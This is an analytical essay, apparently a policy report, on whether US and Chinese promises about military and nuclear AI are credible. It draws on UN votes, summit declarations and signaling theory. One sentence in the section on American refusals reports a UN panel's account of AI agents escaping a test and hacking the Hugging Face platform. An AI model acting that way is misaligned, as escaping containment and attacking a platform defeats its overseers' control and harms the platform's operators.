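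Their stated objection has some basis. The only benefits of AI that the Assembly acknowledged were for disarmament, such as helping to verify that countries had got rid of their weapons. It did not mention that AI might help officers recognize a false alarm. Countries that voted for the resolution or abstained had similar reservations. Switzerland voted for it but said that it could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained, although its delegate told the United Nations committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate also said that AI might improve command systems and that governments did not yet share an understanding of the concepts involved.

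RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before it came to the Assembly. China may also have had a reason unrelated to AI to dislike the call for published doctrines. A country with a smaller arsenal than its rival's may think that secrecy protects it from a first strike, which would make it reluctant to describe its command systems. After the vote, the American delegate accused China of building up its nuclear forces rapidly and opaquely.

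Mennesson and Harjani suggest a less flattering explanation: the nuclear powers wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, which even a nonbinding resolution can create. Egypt, which voted in favor, complained that the text had lost much of its ambition during the negotiations, and that the nuclear powers had rejected it despite the efforts of Mexico, its main sponsor, to win their support. If so, better wording might not have won their votes. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that autumn, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that it said the new text could lead toward "a global governance regime" for the technology. The American vote on nuclear command may partly reflect that general hostility to UN rules on AI.

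Either government could have voted in favor with little consequence, because the resolution has no legal force and provides for neither inspectors nor penalties. But compliance would have been easier to check in one respect than compliance with the Lima statement, because anyone can see whether a government has published a doctrine. Other countries could then have pressed a government that voted yes and published nothing. The refusals are therefore slight evidence of how the two governments feel about outside scrutiny.

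The two votes are only slightly informative because a willing government might also have withheld its support. It might accept limits negotiated with its main rival but not limits drafted by countries without nuclear weapons. If 70 percent of willing governments and 85 percent of unwilling ones would have withheld their support, the official's estimate of willingness should fall from 30 percent to about 26. The difference between the American no and the Chinese abstention deserves even less weight, because the abstention committed China to no more than the no vote committed the United States. Abstaining let China avoid opposing a text that cited China's own promise, and probably lost it less goodwill among the 118 countries that voted yes than a no vote would have.

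ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its 81st session in 2026. The disarmament committee was voting on nuclear texts by late October, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a successor to resolution 80/23, or how the two governments voted if it has. A Chinese vote in favor or an American abstention on an unchanged text would suggest that the government had changed its position. A similar shift on a weaker text would be less informative, because the sponsors might have removed what that government disliked.

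### Whether the law ties either government's hands

A government can make a promise harder to break by putting it into law. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 deals with AI and nuclear weapons, but it appears to be only a statement of policy. Its main point is that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. The executive branch had already promised something close to this.

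A statement of policy binds a president a little, because he would have to explain any departure from it to members of Congress, some of whom can see classified programs that Beijing cannot. But the departure would not break any prohibition. A ban on spending money on any system that could launch without a human order would bind him more tightly, because officials could not lawfully pay for the work. Chinese officials still could not inspect the system, but they could read the ban and would notice if Congress repealed it. How much that reassured them would depend on whether they trusted Congress to enforce it.

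It is unclear whether China has published any equivalent. A Chinese law would probably reassure Washington less than an American one would reassure Beijing, since the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the army, and no independent court could hold the leadership to it. A published doctrine would still be useful because it could define what China means by human control. SIPRI used three terms to compare the countries' systems, "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control", and they need not mean the same thing. An officer can exercise judgment about a computer's recommendation without having enough information to reject it. Washington could also compare a published doctrine with what its intelligence agencies observed, but the single sentence from Lima contains very little that could be checked this way.

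### The Shenzhen understanding

The most recent promise covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are even less certain. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November 2026. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he gave more than one version of what the two presidents had agreed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

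The version that requires a person to be involved in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the version that covers only the launch of a major operation would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent did not say what makes an operation major. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who reads a computer's summary before the computer acts is arguably involved without being in control.

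In Lima, both governments put an agreed sentence in writing, but the Shenzhen understanding seems to rest on Bessent's description of it. Xi publicly called for human control without naming any restriction, so Beijing could reject Bessent's account of the details without contradicting Xi. Bessent also had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He may still have reported the conversation accurately, since the two presidents may well have agreed on a principle in private and left the wording for later. Until they agree on wording, each government can decide for itself what it has promised.

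It is hard to see what either government gave up. Neither is likely to want a computer to start a war without human approval, so under the narrowest version of the agreement, both promised something they would have done anyway. The broadest version would require sacrifices, because both countries could gain a military advantage from weapons that react faster than people can. But Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. If he is right, it probably does not require either side to give up a weapon it wants.

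Diplomats in Geneva were discussing binding rules on such weapons that week. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. The talks ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia above all for weakening the result, but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. In December 2025, the United States had voted against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and China had abstained.

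The Shenzhen understanding may have been sincere despite the failure in Geneva. Delegations may have received their instructions before the presidents met, and Washington and Beijing may have preferred to settle the matter between themselves. China's part in the outcome is also less clear than Russia's or America's. But a government could oppose the rules proposed in Geneva and still keep the Shenzhen promise as Bessent last described it, because a human can launch an operation in which machines choose whom to kill. A rival therefore learns little from the promise about whether that government would accept limits on the weapons themselves.

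A breach involving autonomous weapons might be somewhat easier to detect than one inside a nuclear command system, because the weapons leave wreckage and survivors can describe the attack. But wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike, and an army could claim that someone did. Investigators would need the weapon's records and some assurance that nobody had altered them. Bessent did not mention any arrangement for sharing such records, or any penalty for a government that withheld them.

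## Summit declarations and United Nations votes

Besides their bilateral promises in Lima and Shenzhen, the United States and China have taken many more positions on AI alongside other countries, at international summits and in the UN General Assembly. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park, mostly concern civilian technology. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The table lists the main texts from both series and from the UN, none of which are legally binding.

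| Date | Text and what it called for | United States | China | Would signing have cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM, The Hague: responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley AI summit: joint work on the risks of the most advanced AI | Signed | Signed | No |
| Mar 2024 | General Assembly, US-led: safe and trustworthy civilian AI | Led | Joined consensus | No |
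| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement: work on deciding which risks are severe | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Slightly, if others later asked for the results |
| Jul 2024 | General Assembly, China-led: help for developing countries with civilian AI | Joined consensus | Led | Slightly for the US, because of its chip controls |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM, Seoul: risk assessments and human control, including over nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Slightly for China, which had not clearly made the nuclear pledge |
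| Nov 2024 | General Assembly committee, military AI: a report on governments' views | In favor | Did not oppose or abstain | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris AI summit: open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | No |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly, military AI: informal talks in Geneva | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | No |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña: testing, legal reviews, record keeping | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Slightly, with exemptions for national security |
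| Feb 2026 | General Assembly, scientific panel: 40 experts to assess AI | Against | In favor | Slightly, through outside scrutiny |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi AI summit: widely shared benefits, trustworthy AI | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Oct 2026 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons: negotiate rules | Against | Abstained | Possibly, if talks led to binding rules |

Reuters reports conflict on whether China endorsed the Hague document on military AI. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* (Reuters, 2024) counts China among the governments that endorsed it, as does RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). A 2026 Reuters story in Dawn leaves China out of the group that endorsed the earlier military texts.

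China either voted for each of the two military AI resolutions or did not vote, but the United Nations' published accounts don't show which. A General Assembly committee approved the first by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted the second by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as the United Nations reported in December 2025. Both accounts name only the governments that voted against or abstained, and China is not among them.

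### Signatures that anyone would give

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration about two weeks after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Both could sign and keep competing, because the declaration left each country free to set its own policies on risk.

The New Delhi declaration was even weaker. It included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and it emphasized respect for national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the number at 91. The Trump administration endorsed it a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, which is better evidence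 that the New Delhi text imposed no real limits than that the administration had become more open to them.

The China-led resolution of July 2024 called for a fair and nondiscriminatory business environment for AI. The Biden administration supported it but kept American chip controls, which discriminate against China by design. China could call this hypocritical, but it could not show a breach, because the General Assembly had not defined a fair environment.

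A rival also learns less from a signature if the government signs almost everything, and should ignore one that the government would give whatever its type. Biden's government supported all seven of the texts in the table that date from his presidency. China has supported six of the seven civilian texts, all but the ministers' statement in Seoul.

### What the American refusals reveal

Since Trump returned to office, the United States has endorsed only one of the six texts in the table, the New Delhi declaration. Refusing the others had a diplomatic downside. When the General Assembly approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing it. AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The United States would have voted with them if it had wanted above all to look cooperative.

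The administration must therefore have valued something else more than the goodwill it gave up. It may not want limits on American AI, it may distrust the organizations that propose them, or it may be speaking to voters and companies at home. These explanations lead to different predictions about which texts it would refuse.

A government that only wanted to avoid limits would have had little reason to oppose the panel, which can publish assessments but cannot make a government or a laboratory do anything. Its 40 members, who include two American and two Chinese experts, serve for three years. The panel does bring some scrutiny. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that in September 2026 the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and hacked the platform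 Hugging Face. American companies may attract more of this attention than Chinese ones because they disclose more. But the United States could not prevent the panel's creation by voting against it, so its vote served mainly to express opposition.

Distrust of the United Nations explains that vote better. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and objected to giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The American delegation had opposed the 2025 military AI resolution on similar grounds. In October 2026 it argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

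The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement and the A Coruña document, although the UN ran neither summit. Dislike of the hosts may have contributed to these refusals. Several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive regulation of AI in front of European leaders who had recently introduced extensive AI rules.

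The Trump administration was willing to hold international talks on autonomous weapons but objected to binding rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that in early October 2026 the administration proposed a five-year process to write a nonbinding instrument. Later that month it voted against a resolution, supported by 163 states, that urged governments to negotiate rules. At the Geneva talks in November it again opposed binding rules, which nearly 100 countries wanted, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

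The speeches and votes may also have been aimed at audiences at home, which is harder to rule out. Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, was plainly suited to his supporters. But few voters follow a disarmament committee, so this explanation fits the speeches better than the votes.

The refusals probably reflect a general policy against global governance of AI and a more specific unwillingness to accept binding rules on weapons. They should make an official in Beijing somewhat more doubtful that Washington would accept limits, but they are not five separate pieces of evidence if they all follow from one policy. In an invented example, the official starts with a 30 percent estimate that Washington is willing, and thinks that 40 percent of willing governments and 80 percent of unwilling ones would adopt such a policy.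 Learning of the policy should lower the estimate to about 18 percent, and further refusals that follow from it should not change the estimate. An official who treated all five refusals as independent, each twice as likely from an unwilling government, would end up at about 1 percent and might stop looking for a deal.

The refusals, like Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, do not show what Washington would accept in an agreement with Beijing alone. None of the texts in the table offered the United States a limit that China would also have to prove it was keeping.

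### China's yes votes and its military exceptions

China's yes votes have not constrained it, although its record looks more cooperative than that of the United States. No text it supported required it to slow a laboratory's work, admit an inspector or give up a weapon. The scientific panel cannot compel a Chinese company to reveal anything, and outsiders cannot check anything the Bletchley and Paris signatories promised.

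Some of the votes also served Chinese interests directly. Beijing has long complained that American export controls keep technology from developing countries, including China. Its representative repeated the complaint in the committee session that approved the 2024 military AI resolution, saying that such restrictions damage supply chains. Resolutions about sharing AI more widely support that argument, so China would vote for them whether or not it was willing to enter an AI agreement.

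Military texts are a better test because China has more to lose from them. Beijing endorsed a modest document in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint included the broad American formula on nuclear weapons, which goes further than the sentence Xi agreed to in Lima two months later, so refusing it did not mean rejecting human control altogether.

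China's choices also depended on what each text would have governments do. China did not oppose the General Assembly's military AI resolutions, which provided for a report and informal talks. It did not endorse the texts from the Seoul and A Coruña summits, in which governments described how armed forces should behave.

A government could have endorsed REAIM's A Coruña declaration with little difficulty. It invited governments to keep records that auditors could use, to train the people who operate AI systems, and to review the legality of new weapons. It even suggested visits to facilities, but only "where feasible and consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, but neither China nor the United States is on it.

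Both refusals are slight evidence of discomfort with outside expectations about military AI, since either government could have signed and then invoked national security whenever it liked. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a nonbinding text. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to be limited when their adversaries are not. A government in that position might accept limits if its rival did too, so its refusal is weaker evidence of its type than it first seems.

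China abstained on the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, as it had on a similar text the year before. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, told Excélsior that Beijing was being deliberately ambiguous. China says it favors a legally binding instrument "when conditions have matured", but Beijing can decide when that is, so the promise does not commit it to anything yet. The abstention leaves open the possibility that China will accept such an instrument, while the American no vote appears to rule that out for the United States. But a government unwilling to accept one would also have reason to abstain, because abstaining earns goodwill without requiring any change in its weapons.

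The United States would learn even less from China's position on a Russian draft about civilian AI. A UN committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57 on 25 November 2026, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It is unclear how China voted. The Russian technology site CNews reported that the sponsors wanted, among other things, to prevent a few companies and countries from monopolizing AI, so a Chinese vote in favor would mainly have been a vote against American dominance.

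### Leader and follower at the Security Council

The United States and China both stated their general positions on 23 September 2026, at a Security Council meeting that France convened on the risks of the most advanced AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quoted him describing the United States as the leader in "frontier superintelligence". The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he wanted international bodies to focus on sharing good practices.

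China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. According to CNews, he called for a consensus-based global governance system to be set up as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency arrangements. He also wanted technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

These positions are roughly what one would expect from each country's place in the race. A country that thinks it is ahead has more to lose from limits on everyone, while a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, whether or not it would accept limits itself. Fu's proposals would also have required less change in China than in the United States, since China already regulates algorithms and training data. A system based on consensus would let Beijing block any rule it disliked.

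The US lead in AI cannot fully explain the American position, though. The United States also led in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration signed every declaration and sponsored a UN resolution. The policy Kratsios described was his government's choice. It concerned global institutions, and in the same week Washington still agreed with Beijing on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

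Fu could have revealed more by proposing inspections of the largest training runs and offering to begin with one in China, because a Chinese government that did not want inspections would have risked having to allow one. Kratsios could have taken a similar risk by rejecting a global system but naming a limit that Washington would accept if China did. Instead, each speaker made a statement that his rival already expected.

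### How fast a position can change

In 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, as Klare notes. In 2025 it voted against the next one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The 2024 resolution called for a report on governments' views, and the 2025 resolution went slightly further by calling for three days of informal talks and a summary of them. Neither resolution restricted a weapon, so the change of president explains the reversal better than the change of text does.

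Similarly, Biden's government endorsed the military AI blueprint in Seoul, but Trump's did not endorse its successor in A Coruña. The US refused to sign the Paris declaration about three weeks after Trump's inauguration.

These reversals show that a new president can change American policy on international AI rules within weeks, with little apparent penalty to himself. They do not prove that the underlying American willingness to accept limits changed. The Biden administration could have cast the same yes votes even if it was unwilling to accept binding limits, and the Trump administration could have cast the same no votes even if it would accept limits with China alone.

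Beijing should take this into account even when it has good evidence about the current president. Suppose Chinese officials start out 30 percent confident that a US president would accept limits, and evidence about the current one raises that to 72 percent. If they see an even chance that his successor will share his attitude, and would otherwise return to 30 percent, their estimate for the next government should be 51 percent, halfway between the two.

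China's position on military AI also changed, without a change of leader. It endorsed the Hague document in February 2023 but declined the blueprint 19 months later. The later text was more demanding, so it is difficult to tell whether Beijing had become less willing to accept limits or would have rejected the same terms in 2023. A long-serving leader makes policy more stable only if his own views are stable, and outsiders know little about how Xi's views on AI limits have developed.

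### Do treaties select their members or change them?

A signature that reveals little about a government might still matter if it changes what the government does afterward. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether even binding treaties do this.

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this may not show that treaties work, because governments may prefer treaties that require little of them. The three defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Governments usually have more to gain from cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger penalties to secure compliance.

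Suppose ten countries that already test AI models before release sign a promise to do so. If all ten are still testing a year later, they have all complied, but the promise has not changed their behavior.

Later work tried to measure the effect using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), replied that these governments were already different before they accepted. The Fund encouraged them to remove their restrictions first and to sign when they expected to be able to comply. After she adjusted for this, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. She argued that the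 treaty mainly screened its members, attracting governments already inclined to comply.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They questioned the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's result and compared governments that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that had not. Those that had accepted it still imposed fewer restrictions, which suggests that the obligation constrained them. A treaty may both attract mostly willing governments and make it harder for them to change course later.

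If a treaty mostly screens out governments that are unwilling to comply, a rival can treat a signature as good evidence that the signer is willing. If the treaty mostly constrains governments after they sign, some unwilling ones may sign too. The signature is then weaker evidence of willingness, but the rival can place more trust in what the signer does next.

Article VIII could separate willing governments from unwilling ones, or restrain those that accepted it, because it specified what governments must not do and the Fund monitored compliance. The texts in the table have no such monitoring, and most describe conduct too vaguely for anyone to identify a breach. An unwilling government has little reason not to sign and can easily carry on as before once it has. The Bletchley and New Delhi signatures therefore do not show which governments are willing, and they do little to restrain any of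 them.

Officials can still compare a government's conduct before and after it signs a declaration. At the military AI summit in A Coruña, governments encouraged one another to name an official to coordinate the responsible use of military AI. If China endorsed that request at the next summit, due in Nairobi in April 2027, and then appointed someone, the endorsement might have changed its conduct a little. Officials would learn less from an American endorsement, because the Pentagon already has a chief digital and AI officer.

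## Four kinds of cost and what each one shows

The builder who promised a kitchen by June could back up his word in four ways. He could agree to take $500 off the bill for every week he is late. He could buy the family a stove and never get the money back. He could pay for their takeout every Friday for a year, whether or not the kitchen is ready. Or he could hand over $3,000 and get it back if he finishes on time. An overbooked builder would have more reason to avoid the first and last offers, because only those cost him more if he finishes late.

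Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two such methods. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will bear only if they later break their word, like the builder's penalty clause. They sink costs when they bear them at once, whatever they do later, like the stove. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two more by separating when the sender bears the cost from whether the cost depends on later conduct. The sender bears an installment cost, like the takeout, over time, whatever it does. It bears a reducible cost, like the deposit, at once and recovers it if it keeps its word.

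| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Sender loses only if it breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at once | Sunk cost (the stove) | Reducible cost (the deposit) |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost (the takeout) | Tied hands (the penalty clause) |

Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing the base is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops, the usual example of a sunk cost, also ties a government's hands, because a ready army is more likely to win, which gives the government more reason to fight.

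During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Quek counts this as a reducible cost because the evacuation would have been worth its cost if war had come. A government could similarly back a promise about AI by installing monitoring equipment in its data centers before signing an agreement. It would waste the money if it then refused to let anyone use the equipment.

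The right-hand column of the table matters most for limits on AI. A stove costs an overbooked builder the same as a free one, so it deters the overbooked one only if he has less to gain from the job. But a state that means to race may have more to gain from being believed than a willing state, and it would then match any sunk or installment cost the willing state would accept. Penalties and deposits avoid this problem because only a state that breaks its word incurs the penalty or loses the deposit. Sunk and installment costs can still work if the same act hurts an unwilling state more, as inspections would if that state had a program to hide.

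Another weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop paying. A law that promised ten years of funding for foreign inspectors in American data centers would depend on later Congresses to provide the money. Quek notes that a sender may also need to tie its hands so that others believe it will keep paying.

### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty ties a government's hands if it is larger than what the government would gain by breaking its promise. Suppose Washington and Beijing are considering a cap on training runs, and each would gain 60 from the other's restraint. An honest government would lose 20 in progress by respecting the cap, while a government tempted to cheat would lose 50 because it has bigger plans.

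If the penalty for cheating is 30, the tempted government would net 10 by keeping its word (60 minus 50) and 30 by breaking it (60 minus 30), so it would sign and then cheat. If the penalty is 55, it would net only 5 by cheating, so it would sign and comply. The honest government would save only 20 by cheating, so it would keep its word in either case.

With the penalty at 55, both governments sign, so their rival cannot tell them apart by their signatures. The rival may not mind, since both will respect the cap. Now suppose that the tempted government would lose 70 by respecting the cap and that the penalty is 75. Signing would leave it 10 worse off if it complied and 15 worse off if it cheated, so it would not sign. Only the honest government would sign, and its signature would reveal its type.

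These figures apply when the rival catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 55 averages 27.5 per breach and no longer deters a government that would save 50 by cheating. The penalty would have to exceed 100. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for a harsher penalty.

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) find the same possibilities in a model of military threats. A large enough cost of backing down either makes a weakly committed state stand firm or discourages it from making the threat. If the cost is too small, the state can bluff.

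In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war, because a leader who faces too heavy a penalty for backing down may have to fight. A government that tied itself to a cap on AI would instead risk being kept in the agreement by the penalty for leaving while its rival secretly exceeded the cap. It would therefore want the penalty to lapse if the rival cheated first.

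### Quek's experiments

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They all read about a Country X that threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and one of three sizes: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". People in the reducible-cost group, for example, read that X had already paid the cost and would get it back only if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

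| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only if X could recover it. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 worked no better than no cost. Fearon had suggested that a weak signal might reveal that the sender is not committed enough to send a stronger one, and Quek's results fit this. A large cost clearly helped with sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs. With installment costs, the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could have been chance. People may have discounted payments that X had yet to make.

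The rows are harder to compare with one another. When the cost was zero, all four groups read about what was in effect the same threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have mattered a great deal, so the higher numbers in the tied-hands row may not mean that tied hands are more convincing than sunk costs. The experiments also asked about a threat by an invented country, not about whether to trust a real rival's promise to hold back.

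If promises work in a similar way, a token sacrifice would gain a government very little. A modest contribution to an international AI safety fund might even look like a substitute for something more serious. Even a small deposit that the government could recover only by complying would be worth more.

### Do audiences punish leaders who break their word?

Most research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the penalties that voters, elites or other states impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of them, using survey experiments. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger when the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically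 active people. Tomz tentatively suggested that citizens impose it because they care about their country's or leader's reputation abroad.

The political penalty for backing down may be too small to make a threat credible. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the penalty for going to war. A president who expected to lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting would still back down, and a rival who knew this would not take the threat seriously.

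Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit them to act. They preferred to warn of unspecified consequences, which made a retreat easier to explain. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

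Audience costs may work mainly by stopping leaders from making threats they might not keep, in which case historians would seldom see a leader incur them. Snyder and Borghard tried to allow for this by examining whether fear of these costs affected leaders' tactics, and they still found little sign that it did. Real voters also have other things to think about, while survey participants have just read two paragraphs about a broken promise. The experiments therefore probably show that people dislike inconsistency, but exaggerate how much a leader would suffer for it.

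An agreement on AI would also involve a promise to hold back, which may be harder to enforce at home than a threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compared presidents who backed out of threats with presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. Americans disapproved of the broken promise as well. A later attempt to repeat the experiment did not find this, so the penalty may depend on the time and circumstances. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that hawkish voters have little motive to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary, which would make the penalty weak.

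Other countries might punish a broken promise when voters don't. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Researchers told some of them that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and their belief in Japan's by 0.16 points. But it did not make them significantly less willing to work with either government. If China broke a promise about AI, Americans might therefore be more suspicious of its next promise but still be ready to negotiate.

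### What this means for Washington and Beijing

An American president who announced a limit on AI would not bind himself very tightly. If he dropped it, the voters most likely to object would be those who had wanted it, and many of them may not be his supporters. He could also say that China had cheated or that the technology had changed. In 2019 Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, with little visible damage to his standing at home. A president would bind himself more by getting Congress to write the limit into law, since he would then need its help to undo it.

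Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still answer to a domestic audience. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that senior officials in many autocracies can punish a leader who backs down, although this is less likely where the leader controls their careers and the security services. Xi has concentrated so much power in his own hands that outsiders have difficulty identifying anyone who would punish him for abandoning an AI agreement.

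The wider public can matter too. Jessica Chen Weiss studied nationalist protests in China, which the government sometimes permits and sometimes prevents. Permitting them can show resolve, because crowds are dangerous to disperse and may turn on a government that looks weak. Beijing has no obvious equivalent for showing restraint, since crowds are unlikely to demand that it respect a cap on training runs. In a survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that leaders could soften public disapproval of backing down by appealing to the country's peaceful identity. Such appeals would make it easier for Beijing to accept a limit, but the finding also suggests that public opinion binds the government less firmly than its diplomats sometimes imply.

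Audience costs can make a promise credible only if the rival expects the leader to face them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,404 Americans judged a threat from a foreign country. They expected a dictator to face about the same audience costs as a democratic leader for backing down. If American officials think the same way, they may overestimate how tightly Chinese leaders have bound themselves. Officials in Beijing may make the opposite mistake about American leaders. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not understand the domestic pressures on democratic leaders in the way audience cost theory requires.

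Domestic audiences thus give each government only modest reason to believe the other. The rival's response is probably a more dependable penalty. If Beijing broke a cap, Washington could resume large training runs or tighten its chip controls, whether or not anyone in China cared about their government's consistency.

### Why it is harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one

Fearon and Quek focused mainly on threats, where a state wants to convince its rival that it will fight. Agreements on AI depend on reassurance, where a state wants to convince its rival that its aims are limited. Yoder argues that reassurance is usually harder, partly because even a sincere state bears a cost when it reassures a rival.

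A determined state loses little by making a public threat, because it expects to carry it out. If it also buys tanks, it can use them in the war. But a peaceful state that scraps its tanks to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to everyone else. Similarly, a government that accepted a cap on AI in good faith would give up medical and commercial benefits, and it might worry that a third country would catch up. It might therefore prefer a weaker gesture, which an insincere government could easily copy.

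The same reasoning applies to treaty terms. According to Yoder, an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if it favors the rival, because a hostile state would gladly sign one that favored itself. A cap on AI that hurt both countries equally might be fair, but signing it would be weaker evidence of good intentions than signing a cap that hurt the signer more.

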